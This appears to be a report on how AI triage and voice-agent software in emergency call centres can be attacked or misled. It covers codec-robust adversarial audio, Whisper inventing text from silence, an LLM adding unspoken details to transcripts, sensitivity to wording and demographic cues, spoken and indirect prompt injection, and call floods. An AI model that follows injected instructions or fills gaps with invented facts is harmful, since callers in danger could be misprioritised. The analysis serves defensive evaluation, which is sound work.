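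Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, tested conditions closer to a phone call. In one scenario, a customer makes a routine request to a bank's voice agent, and a hidden disturbance in the sound makes the agent output a sentence the attacker chose, such as a transfer confirmation. The researchers then compressed the sound, as an internet call would. Compression had defeated most earlier attacks because they hid the disturbance in details that people hardly notice, which compression discards. Roh and colleagues instead put the disturbance in the part of the sound that compression keeps. They searched for the disturbance in the internal representation of a neural codec, a program that learns to compress sound.

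In a test with 50 banking requests, Qwen2-Audio produced the attacker's chosen sentence word for word in 80% to 88% of cases after the audio was compressed with Opus, a common format for internet calls. A conventional disturbance, prepared for compression in the same way, succeeded in at most 26% of cases. These figures are for bitrates of 64 kilobits per second and above, which is high for a phone call.

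The attack needed a much louder disturbance. The speech was only about 5.8 decibels louder than the disturbance, or roughly twice its amplitude, so a person could probably hear that something was wrong even though the words remained intelligible. A call-taker might dismiss it as a bad line. The attack also needed full access to the target model, and a disturbance made for one of the three models tested did not work on the other two. A voice agent that runs on an open model with no human listening would be the most exposed, so a centre has reason to ask which model its agent uses.

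### What the phone line removes

A phone line changes the sound before it reaches the software. It weakens many attacks, though some more than others.

The first loss is bandwidth, because a traditional line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, whereas recognisers usually accept frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The line removes anything hidden above its range, including the ultrasonic commands that have worked on nearby voice assistants. Newer "HD" calls carry a wider range, so an attack could work on one call and fail on another. In Roh and colleagues' attack, 88.4% of the disturbance's energy was below 4,000 hertz, so even a traditional line would carry most of it. However, 42% was below 400 hertz, and the line would cut some of that.

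Compression can weaken these attacks. Carlini and Wagner could make their disturbance survive MP3 compression, but only by making it about 15 decibels louder. Roh and colleagues' banking attack on Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model from Alibaba, succeeded in 82% of cases without compression, 76% at 64 kilobits per second and 36% at 16. Mobile calls often use about 12 to 24 kilobits per second, so the 36% figure is the most relevant to them. Roh and colleagues tested Opus, MP3 and AAC but not G.711, an old format still common for phone calls. Because G.711 compresses speech only lightly, it might weaken the attack less than mobile formats do.

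The network can also drop packets of sound or deliver them late. This should damage any attack that relies on an exact sequence of numbers, and an attacker cannot predict which packets will be lost. Packet loss also affects honest callers. *Efficient VoIP Communications through LLM-based Real-Time Speech Reconstruction and Call Prioritization* (Venkateshperumal, Rafi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which losses of 5% to 10% significantly reduced call quality.

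Background noise can similarly disrupt an attack, but it also makes ordinary speech harder to recognise. It destroyed Carlini and Wagner's quietest disturbances, even at levels that left normal transcripts unchanged, and a version that withstood noise had to be about 10 decibels louder. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 3.5% on clean English recordings and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. The recordings differed, so noise may not explain the whole gap. Even so, relying on noise as a defence would be unwise.

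### An attack over a real mobile call

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, developed an attack for phone calls and tested it on a real network. They wanted to help dissidents escape automated surveillance of their conversations. The title comes from a real error in which a recogniser transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

The attack removes sound instead of adding it. A program splits the speech into components, discards the faintest ones and rebuilds the speech from the rest. People understand speech well without these components, but recognisers depend on them. The program varies how many components it discards until it finds the smallest number that causes an error, which takes at most 15 queries to the recogniser. The program cannot control what the wrong transcript contains.

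The researchers could make each of the five recognisers in the main test fail on at least 85% of words while keeping the speech comprehensible by their own measure. Google's model for phone calls was the most resistant, presumably because its training data included noisy calls. Changing a single speech sound could also make Facebook's Wit recogniser get about seven of the next ten words wrong, compared with two for Google's standard model.

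Abdullah and colleagues then took recordings that had already fooled the recognisers, sent them over AT&T's mobile network to an iPhone, and transcribed what arrived. The better of their two methods still caused errors, and only DeepSpeech and Wit consistently withstood it. Some errors would have occurred anyway, because a mobile call degrades unaltered speech too. Still, the attack's success makes sense, because it adds no delicate signal for the network to destroy, and the network cannot restore the components it removed.

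Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. Abdullah and colleagues estimated that 42% to 87% of recordings made to fool Google's phone model would also fool the other recognisers, but they based this on how distorted the recordings were and did not play them to the other models. They also concluded that the changes did not hinder human listeners, but the altered speech was probably a little harder to understand. Among 61 people who transcribed a recording over the phone, accuracy was 98% on unaltered speech and 90% on altered speech. The difference (p = 0.024) was not significant at the strict threshold they had chosen (p < 0.01), but it would have been at the usual threshold of 0.05.

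This attack would do little to raise a call's priority, since a clear lie works better than a garbled transcript. It could help a caller get past a filter for suspicious words, because a call-taker would still understand the story.

All of these experiments attacked general-purpose recognisers or audio-language models, not emergency products. Google's phone model is the nearest equivalent. The results show that the components of emergency software may have weaknesses, but they do not give a failure rate for Corti's prompts or Aurelian's voice agents. Those products may use different recognisers, extra filters or training on real calls, any of which could make them more or less vulnerable.

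### Text from silence and noise

Speech recognisers can also invent text without an attack. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), whose results Zolkepli summarises, ran more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank through Whisper. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up connections between people. Invented text was more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. Aphasia, a language disorder, often follows a stroke, so these speakers resemble some of the people who most need an ambulance.

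The rate could be higher across a whole emergency call, which contains many separate stretches of speech and silence. A caller may put the phone down to give chest compressions or search for a defibrillator. Such gaps cause trouble because Whisper relies on learned patterns of which words usually follow one another when the audio contains little usable information, and it produces fluent text instead of stopping.

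Newer tests have used recordings that contain no speech at all, so any text is an invention:

| Recogniser | Sound | Recordings that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Quiet room (42 recordings) | 61.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Music (600 recordings) | 97.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | City noises | 95.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Other non-speech sounds | 40.3% |
| FunASR | Noise | 29.3% |
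| Qwen3-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |

The first two results are Zolkepli's, and the third comes from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The 40.3% comes from Barański and colleagues, as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The last three are from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026). That paper's own model, built to recognise whispering, invented text on only 4.5% of the noise recordings. Its developers also compiled the test set, so an independent test might be less favourable.

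The figures for Whisper differ so much partly because the sounds differ and partly because researchers count differently. Zolkepli's 61.9% includes only transcripts that contain words. If a lone full stop counts as text, the rate for the same 42 recordings is 100%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) uses this broader definition and counts any output. The narrower count is more useful for an emergency centre, since a stray full stop will not change a call's priority.

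Even the narrower count overstates the danger, because Whisper tends to produce a small set of stock phrases, such as thanking people for watching, that a call-taker would recognise as nonsense. It seems to have learned these from video subtitles. The danger comes from plausible inventions, and the table gives no basis for estimating how often they would occur in a call about a fire or a stabbing.

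Training can reduce invented text, but it can also make a system miss real speech, which can be worse. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained to ignore non-speech sounds. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent recordings, but it produced nothing for 58% of recordings in which a word or phrase was repeated, and a frightened caller may well say "help" several times. Zolkepli's own best version, trained both on audio without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the stock phrases, cut the rate on silence to 2.4% and recognised more spoken phrases than the original. It still wrote words on 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

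### Gunfire, screams and other voices

A hoaxer can play recorded gunfire or screams behind a false story, mainly to convince the call-taker. The sounds also reach the software, where their effect is harder to predict. An ordinary speech recogniser can only output words, so it may ignore a gunshot, miss the words spoken over it, or transcribe a sentence that nobody said.

Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested something close to this. They took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before the speech, after it or both, sometimes overlapping the words, which produced 416,000 files. They chose these arrangements because they had found that added sounds often made Whisper invent text. The attacker therefore needs only a second device to play the sound, with no access to the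 model and no calculation.

An attacker who can make the software turn noise into words is still far from controlling a call's priority. They cannot know which words a noise will produce, and most would probably have nothing to do with an emergency. The city noises in the table above come from a collection that includes gunshots and sirens, but the 95.2% covers all its categories together, from street music to drilling, so it does not show that gunfire is especially likely to produce text, let alone text about a shooting. An audio-language model might be easier to influence because it can interpret the sound itself as evidence of a shooting.

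Unless the software separates speakers, it may combine the caller's words with those of a bystander or a television. A man reporting a minor fall while a crime drama plays behind him could appear to be reporting a murder. Barański and colleagues added only non-speech sounds, so their results do not show how often this would happen. An attacker could play a recording of someone else talking, but a hoax caller could more simply say the same words. Interference would matter more on a genuine call, where someone in the room could talk over the caller and drown out or contradict part of the report.

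### Language models that fill the gaps

Venkateshperumal and colleagues built a prototype that uses a language model to repair broken speech in emergency calls. One program transcribes the caller, and another finds similar calls in a collection of past transcripts. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then uses the transcript and the similar calls to predict what the caller is most likely saying. The goal is sensible, since people may call while choking, whispering or losing their signal, but the predicted sentence may not be what the caller said.

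In one test, the raw transcript included "gun short school gun someone is having gun in school". The language model reported a person with a gun at the school and added "I heard gunshots". The addition may be correct, because "gun short" could be a mishearing of "gunshot". But the transcript does not establish that the caller heard shots, and police may respond differently to a visible gun than to shooting in progress. Venkateshperumal and colleagues treated the addition as valuable context.

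Another transcript read "back pain help ambulance not moving". Elsewhere, the paper describes this case as a person with back pain who cannot move. The language model instead described a caller with back pain and added a second person who was not moving and was possibly unconscious. In a third case, the transcript was a jumble of words about a bicycle, and the model replied that it could not tell what the caller meant, which is a much safer answer.

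The prototype scored 100% for "conceptual precision" in every test, including the gun and back-pain cases. Venkateshperumal and colleagues also measured how closely the output matched a reference text, but counted a lower match as better because they took it to mean that the model was adding useful detail. This measure cannot detect invented facts, which may even improve the score. A better test would count every statement in the output that the caller did not make.

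Such a system could also help a hoaxer. If the caller said a few alarming words on a crackling line, the language model would fill in the rest with details from genuine emergencies. The resulting text could be more coherent than the call and lack the odd phrasing that makes call-takers suspicious. The call-taker would have heard how little the caller said, but a police officer who received only the text would not know which parts were guesses. The system could mark the guessed words and keep the original transcript beside them, but in an emergency there may be little time to compare the two versions.

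## Words and stories that change the priority

A triage model can give a call the wrong priority even when the transcript is perfect. The caller may be lying, in which case the model can interpret the words correctly and still choose the wrong priority. An honest caller may describe an emergency in words that the model rates too high or too low. If the software uses a language model, it may also follow something the caller says as an instruction. Better training mainly helps the model rate honest descriptions correctly and does little to protect against lies.

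### How words add up to a score

The simplest triage models give every word or phrase a weight and add up the weights. In Copenhagen, only 0.66% of the calls that the cardiac arrest model processed concerned a confirmed arrest, so the odds of an arrest on a randomly chosen call were about 1 to 151. The words and phrases in a call must supply enough evidence to multiply those odds by 151 before an arrest is as likely as not.

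A phrase multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in calls about arrests than in other calls. Models usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of an arrest = starting log-odds + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each weight w is the natural logarithm of one phrase's likelihood ratio. The starting value is ln(1/151), or about −5.0, and an even chance corresponds to 0. The likelihood ratios in this example are invented:

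| The caller says | Odds multiplied by | Weight | Running total | Probability of an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| "He collapsed" | 10 | +2.3 | −2.7 | 6% |
| "He isn't breathing" | 30 | +3.4 | +0.7 | 66% |
| "He's talking to me now" | 1/50 | −3.9 | −3.2 | 4% |

Even a phrase as alarming as "he isn't breathing" would raise the probability of cardiac arrest to only 17% on its own. The real model's alerts were about equally strong evidence. Each one multiplied the odds by about 33 (the model's sensitivity of 85.0% divided by its false alarm rate of 2.6%). An alert would have had to multiply the odds by 151 to make cardiac arrest as likely as not, so most of the alerts that Blomberg and colleagues recorded were false.

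*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses models of this additive kind as a baseline for sorting patients' messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency. Each model assigns weights to up to 5,000 words and two-word phrases, which it learned from 700 messages labelled by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who checked Claude's labels on another 300 messages changed 38% of them, so the weights probably reflect many of its mistakes. More complex models did better but still scored low on a measure that averages performance over the four levels and has a maximum of 1. The best language model scored 0.475, and the best classifier trained on the 700 messages, a neural network, scored 0.378.

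Adding weights also ignores context. The phrase "isn't breathing" adds 3.4 whether the caller is talking about her husband or the neighbour's dog. Neural networks also use the surrounding words, so an attacker cannot rely on a single alarming phrase to mislead them, but their output still depends on what the caller says.

### Why a false alarm is easier than a missed one

Because the Copenhagen model updated its estimate every second, an alert could come at any point in the call. If p(t) is the estimated probability after t seconds and θ is the alert threshold, then:

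- the software raises an alert if p(t) > θ at any moment
- it stays silent only if p(t) ≤ θ at every moment

Someone who wants a false alarm therefore needs to push the score over the threshold only once. With a threshold of 50%, the invented call above would set off an alert at "he isn't breathing", and the reassuring sentence that follows would come too late to stop it. To prevent an alert, a person has to keep the score below the threshold for the whole call, even though the call-taker asks directly whether the patient is breathing.

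The cardiac arrest calls in the trial lasted nearly seven minutes on average, or roughly 400 updates. These updates are far from independent, because little changes from one second to the next. But even ten independent moments, each with a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, would give a 65% chance of at least one alert.

An attacker may not need to prevent the alert, though. The alert came about 1.4 minutes into the call on average, and keeping the score down for another two minutes could be enough to harm a patient whose heart has stopped. A test should therefore record both whether the alert came and how long it was delayed.

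The asymmetry is reversed in software that looks for minor cases, such as the system behind Seattle's nurse-line prompts. If such software acted on the first low score, one reassuring sentence early in the call could trigger the prompt, and a worse symptom mentioned later might not cancel it. Software that calculates a single score at the end of the questions would not have this bias towards one error.

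### A false story that the model understands correctly

Suppose a caller invents a shooting and describes it just as a real witness would. A model that classifies the call as a shooting has interpreted the words correctly. If the transcript is the model's only input, its output is the same for the hoax and for a real call with the same transcript. Any change to such a model that lowers the priority of the hoax also lowers the priority of the real call.

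More training data cannot teach a model to tell a hoax from a real call with the same transcript, because the transcript doesn't contain the information that separates them. Few hoaxes copy a real call perfectly, so a model could learn common signs of a hoax, such as mispronounced local names, but a hoaxer who knows those signs can try to avoid them. To tell a convincing lie from the truth, the centre needs evidence from outside the story, such as the caller's location or a second witness.

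People can also mislead a model by playing down an emergency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions, the patient's family or friends made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable, the tool's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% of responses without one (8 of 240). The remarks had no significant effect in clear cases.

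This weakness is real but limited. Of the 32 shifted responses, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. Only 21 of the 40 shifts in total were towards less urgent care, so a person who wanted to lower the priority could not rely on this method. A relative's opinion is also some evidence, and a human nurse might reasonably give it some weight in a borderline case.

The tool's ordinary errors were more serious. It under-triaged 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department. The 64 responses cover only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. The tool never under-triaged in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. A test that measured only the effect of reassuring remarks would have missed the asthma errors.

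### The same facts in different words

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured how much wording affects medical advice when the facts stay the same. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 1,954 cases from four collections: health questions on Reddit, messages from invented cancer patients, and two sets of exam-style cases. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. With the originals, there were 6,232 scenarios.

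Physicians and five language models answered three yes-or-no questions about the scenarios: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations, and the models gave 226,191 responses. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case.

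On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians (90.5%). With colourful wording, its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points. Gourabathina and colleagues describe this tone as more emotional or colloquial, but the changes were mild, with at most one or two added words per sentence, such as "really" and "very", no words in capitals and no statement that the case was urgent.

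The 10.11-point drop compares different sets of cases, because the 91.7% covers all four collections while the changes of tone covered only the Reddit posts and cancer messages. This difference explains little of the drop, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points within the Reddit posts and 10.3 within the cancer messages. Physicians also lost about five points in each. That figure may overstate the effect of tone on them, because each physician's answers on the original cases had helped form the majority that counted as correct.

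A rewrite could also change the medical facts by accident. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. The last column of this table averages all four kinds of rewrite:

| | Accuracy on original cases | Change on cases where physicians' majority held steady (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
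| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians' steadiness is partly built into this comparison, since it leaves out the cases where their majority changed. The models' losses are more informative. Qwen and Llama were almost equally accurate on the original cases, but Qwen lost nearly four times as many points, so a centre cannot judge a model's stability from its ordinary accuracy. MedGemma was the most stable, but it was also the least accurate to begin with. (DeepSeek's published changes on the three questions average −10.9, not −14.2. One of them, −0.7 for managing at home, is probably a misprint for −10.7.)

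The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. In one case, a slightly more hesitant account of stomach pain made all five models recommend tests that the physicians thought unnecessary. But rewording could also make the recommendations less urgent. In another case, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. In the uncertain version, the patient described "some difficulty" instead of "difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and tests, while the physicians recommended both for either version.

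These results do not give an error rate for emergency calls. The researchers used written posts and case descriptions, with no call-taker to ask what "some difficulty" meant. All five models are older than those now on sale, and newer ones may be more consistent. But nobody optimised the rewrites to deceive. An attacker who could try many wordings and keep the most harmful one would probably do more damage than these rewrites did on average.

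### How callers describe people

A detail about a person can also change the priority, even when it is irrelevant to the danger. For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 pairs of simulated 911 calls. The calls in each pair differed in only one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the police response each call needed on a five-level scale, from none to an immediate specialised response. The researchers told the models to consider only the incident.

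The detail affected the priority mainly when it was unclear how serious the incident was, for example when a man was standing near a monument with a backpack. The effect largely disappeared when the priority was clear from the call, as with a hostage-taking. Signs of religion, such as a hijab or a Muslim name, had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. Gender had a much larger effect in Mandarin than in English, while race had a larger effect in English. A centre that tests its software only in English therefore cannot assume the results apply to other languages.

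A hoaxer can describe an invented suspect however they like, so this bias gives them some influence over the priority of an ambiguous report. They can't rely on it, because in several scenarios the detail shifted the priority in an unexpected direction. The bias seems more likely to harm people through honest calls about someone who merely looks suspicious to the caller.

The statistics are less precise than the 19,800 outputs suggest. Each model processed every version 30 times, but with random variation switched off and only ten combinations of opening and closing phrases, so many of the repeats were presumably near-copies.

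### What robustness training can fix

Robustness training teaches a model to give the same answer when only the wording changes. In a typical version, the model sees an original report x and a rewrite x′, and the training minimises

error on x + λ × difference between f(x) and f(x′)

where λ determines how much consistency matters. This can work because the trainers know the right answer for x′. If the facts are the same, the priority should be the same too.

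No such pair exists for a convincing lie, because the hoax and the real call have the same transcript but different right answers. If trainers labelled the hoax as low priority, the model would learn to give low priority to people who reported the same thing truthfully.

Even for wording, the method covers only the kinds of rewrite that the trainers thought of, and they may disagree about whether a rewrite kept the facts the same. For example, "some difficulty swallowing" could mean a milder problem than "difficulty swallowing". If a model learned to ignore all such differences, it would also ignore callers' real uncertainty.

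*Research on Security Enhancement Methods for Adversarial Robust Large Language Model Intelligent Agents* (Hu, 2026) reports a simulation that fits this pattern. A medical system with robustness training and several other defences failed least often against rewording (6.2% of attacks) and most often against false evidence (11.3%). This support is weak because the paper gives few details of how Hu made the attacks, and the stated sizes of its data sets do not add up to the stated total.

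Developers can also limit how much a caller's wording affects the priority. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system in which a language model selects the guideline that a nurse would use, then answers its questions from a short note about the call, rather than choosing the priority directly. On part of the test data, language models that judged the notes directly over-triaged up to 50% of cases, compared with at most 2% for this system. The developers tested their own product, and they used ordinary notes, not attacks. Still, the design should make tone less important, because adding "really" to a sentence rarely changes the answer to a question such as whether the patient can speak. It does not protect against a caller who answers the questions falsely.

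### Words that the software follows as instructions

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection, a different kind of attack, as input that a model interprets as instructions instead of data. The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the caller's words as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them. A caller could say something that sounds like a new rule for the software, and the model might follow it. A model that only adds up word weights is immune to this attack because it has no instructions to override, so a centre needs to know whether its product contains a language model.

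Speech can carry a prompt injection, just as text can. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that models that take in sound directly can treat the same audio as both data and instructions. Some attacks hide the instruction in noise, but a caller could also speak it aloud, and a phone line carries plain speech much better than hidden noise. A call-taker would probably find such a remark very odd, but no person would hear it on a line that a voice agent answers alone.

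In tests, prompt injection made medical chatbots give unsafe advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe or unsuitable treatment advice in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without one (3.7%). In 75 of the injected conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later. The researchers also tried one scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. In 14 of 15 attempts, the model recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

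Applying the 94.4% to emergency calls would be wrong. The attack altered the patient's messages on their way to the model, as malicious code in a web browser could, and a phone caller has no similar way to change someone else's words. The models also gave advice about treatment, not urgency, and the check on leading models covered only one scenario. Some of the injections were invented research findings, which resemble a false report more than a command, so a filter that looked only for commands might miss them.

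A hoaxer who wants a high priority gains little from injection, because a false story already works and sounds more natural. Injection could be more useful for getting past a filter or falsifying the summary a call-taker reads. An attacker who wanted to lower the priority of someone else's call would have to interfere with that call or with something else the model reads, such as a guideline or a note about an address. Altering such material, called indirect injection, could do more harm, because one altered guideline could affect every honest caller whose case it covers.

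Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 language models on both direct and indirect injection in medical tasks, including triage. Of the benchmark's 9,697 items, 1,226 contain an injection. In the indirect ones, the altered document is already in front of the model, so the results do not show how easily an attacker could get it there. A language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted severe harm separately:

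severe harm rate = attacks causing harm of grade 3 or 4 ÷ all attacks

The researchers compared this with a broader attack success rate that also includes grade 2. The two rates could differ considerably, and a defence that reduced the broader rate did not always reduce severe harm. The absolute rates may be too high, because the grading model produced unusable output in 27.2% of cases and the researchers counted all of these as unsafe. The distinction is still useful for emergency calls. An injection that moves a patient down one place in a queue matters much less than one that sends a patient in cardiac arrest to a nurse line, but a test that only counts successful attacks would count both the same.

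### Accent, dialect and distress

Honest callers can cause the same errors as attackers. Speech recognition handles some accents and dialects badly, but dialect can also affect the priority when the transcript is correct. In Britain, a caller may say that a relative has "taken a funny turn", meaning that they suddenly became faint or confused, possibly because of a stroke. An additive model trained on few examples of the phrase would give it almost no weight, so the score would stay close to the base rate. Little direct evidence exists on how often this happens in emergency calls.

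Distress may have a similar effect. Frightened people exaggerate, hesitate and say "maybe", so they sound much like the rewritten patient messages in Gourabathina and colleagues' study. If a model gives such a caller the wrong priority, the error is a fault in the model rather than the result of an attack.

A test can separate the two causes by comparing each attack with an honest call from the same speaker about the same event:

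effect of the attack = error rate with the attack − error rate for the same speakers without it

Suppose a model gives the wrong priority to 5% of honest calls in standard English, 15% of honest calls in a dialect, and 20% of calls in that dialect that contain an attack. The attack adds five percentage points to the error rate. A tester who compared the attacked dialect calls with honest calls in standard English would attribute 15 points to the attack, and might spend money on security when the model mainly needed training on the dialect. A security filter that treated unusual phrasing as a sign of attack would also delay the callers whom the model already serves badly.

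## Harm done by many calls together

A few dozen false calls can delay help for other callers, even if the triage model scores each false call correctly. The best-documented harm is the loss of call-takers' time. In principle, false calls can also make an invented incident look confirmed, hide a real one, distort the records used to train a model, and reduce staff's trust in its alerts. These other harms are inferred mostly from how such software works.

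### How a queue builds up

Telephone engineers estimate waiting times with a formula called Erlang C. Suppose ten call-takers receive 150 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes on average. The calls need a = 150 × 3/60 = 7.5 call-takers at any moment, so the staff are busy 75% of the time. Because calls arrive irregularly, all ten are sometimes busy at once, and the next caller has to wait:

P(wait) = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a⁹/9! + B), where B = (a¹⁰/10!) × 10/(10 − a)

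mean wait = P(wait) × average call length ÷ (10 − a)

With a = 7.5, 31% of callers wait, and the mean wait over all callers is 0.31 × 180 ÷ 2.5, or about 22 seconds. If 40 false calls of the same length arrive every hour, a rises to 9.5, 83% of callers wait, and the mean wait is about 297 seconds. A 27% increase in calls therefore makes the mean wait about 13 times as long, mainly because spare capacity shrinks from 2.5 call-takers to 0.5. With 50 false calls an hour, there would be no spare capacity and the queue would keep growing.

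These are long-run averages. The average wait would take hours to reach 297 seconds, so a short burst of calls would do less harm. The formula also assumes that nobody hangs up and that the centre has enough lines for everyone waiting, about 16 people on average. Many centres have far fewer spare lines, and their callers would get a busy signal instead.

The length of the false calls matters as much as their number. The FBI's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations* warns that attackers try to keep each call going as long as possible. Forty calls of three minutes each take up two hours of staff time, as much as 1,200 calls that a call-taker can dismiss in six seconds each. Mel Maier, the head of APCO International, told KBIA that synthetic voices now pause and say "um" like a real caller. A voice that can keep a call-taker talking would therefore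 make a small number of false calls much more harmful.

### What a filter saves and what it costs

A filter or voice agent relieves the queue by keeping some calls away from call-takers. Suppose a filter stops 30 of the 40 false calls but also holds back 2% of real ones, or three an hour:

| Situation | Calls per hour reaching call-takers | Callers who wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 150 | 31% | 22 seconds |
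| 40 false calls added | 190 | 83% | 297 seconds |
| 40 false calls added, filter on | 157 | 38% | 32 seconds |
| Ordinary hour, filter on | 147 | 28% | 19 seconds |

During the attack, the filter saves the other callers more than four minutes each, which might justify the risk to three people if someone quickly checks the calls it holds back. In an ordinary hour, it puts three people at the same risk to save the others three seconds each. This is a good reason to switch on such a filter only when every call-taker is busy, as the New Orleans tool does.

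The mean wait is a poor measure of whether the filter is safe. Holding back a real call shortens the queue just as much as holding back a false one, so a filter that held back more real calls could appear to work better. A voice agent saves almost no staff time on false callers who claim to have an emergency, because it transfers them to call-takers.

### One simulated flood and two real ones

In *9-1-1 DDoS*, Guri, Mirsky and Elovici (2016) simulated a flood of emergency calls from phones infected with malicious software. US rules required mobile networks to connect emergency calls even from phones without a subscription, so a phone that concealed its identity would have been very hard to block. The simulation modelled North Carolina's 911 network, with 188 centres and 775 call-taker positions, in the busiest hour of the day. With 6,000 infected phones, half of mobile callers and a fifth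 of landline callers gave up after four or five attempts. Landline callers did better because some centres reserved lines for them. People who got a busy signal kept redialling, which increased the number of genuine calls by 160%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the network data came from 2008. Guri and colleagues also gave the share of the population that would need an infected phone as 0.0006%, when it was about 0.065%. They assumed that a call-taker would need six seconds to recognise a false call, which looks optimistic now that synthetic voices can hold a conversation.

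Real floods of calls have been smaller and easier to trace. In October 2016, an Arizona teenager shared a link that made iPhones call 911 repeatedly. Morris (2016) reported in *iOS Flaw Fuels Teen's Accidental Attack on 911 Emergency Systems* that the link was clicked 1,849 times and that one centre received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. Four agencies received over 300 such calls in three days, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Teen Sentenced After 911 Call System Computer Tampering*. The teenager pleaded guilty and received three years' probation.

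A more serious flood of calls hit central Texas in August 2024, when robocalls disrupted 911 service for 21 agencies. According to KUT's *Hackers attacked the Austin area's 911 call system on Sunday* (2024), the regional body that runs the system heard about the attack around 1 p.m. It traced the calls to AT&T numbers and worked with the company to disconnect them, and service was back to normal by about 8 p.m.

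MS-ISAC and Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Persistent disruptive cyber activity impacting U.S. public safety mission-critical services* (2025) describes what is probably the same attack, though it reports a five-hour disruption. Agencies had trouble hearing callers and lacked location data. Either problem could also affect triage software, since poor audio causes transcription errors and a missing location makes it harder to match a call to an incident.

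In *Hacking 9-1-1* (2019), Goebel inferred from research on other delays that such attacks would make patients' outcomes worse, though no study had yet measured the effect. Goebel also pointed out that false calls could send crews all over a city just before a physical attack. The city would then be short of ambulances and police cars, and a filter that only shortened the phone queue would not help if the false reports still got through.

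### Current networks and defences

Blocking the callers' numbers still seems to be the usual defence. The supplier Intrado often sees floods from one or a few numbers and blocks them, its security chief told Pandagle in an interview (*End the Copper Era*, 2025). This works only while attackers use traceable numbers. *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (2025) still lists a flood from phones with changing identities as a threat, but neither of the real floods above came from such phones.

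The other defences that Guri and colleagues considered all have costs:

| Defence | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Block the phones involved | An infected phone's owner cannot call for help |
| Drop silent calls | Endangers deaf callers, and recorded speech gets through |
| Answer well-identified phones first | Needs more waiting lines than most centres have |
| Find and collect the phones | Would take over a week for most of 6,000 phones |
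| Limit repeated emergency calls inside the phone | Phone makers must protect the limit from malicious software |

The last defence worked best in the simulation, because it stopped the calls before they reached the network.

American centres are moving from copper lines to internet-based networks, which served about 66% of the population by August 2025, according to Intrado. The company's Jeremy DeMar argues in Contact Center Pipeline's *9-1-1 at Risk* that the new networks give attackers more ways in, since they carry more than one voice call at a time. Intrado, which sells the replacement for copper, also says that centres still using it have few options for better security. In FCC (2026), the US telecommunications regulator announced rules to make the new networks reliable and able to pass calls and data to one another. Passing calls on would help a flooded centre only if its neighbours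 had staff to spare, and it could spread the flood to them.

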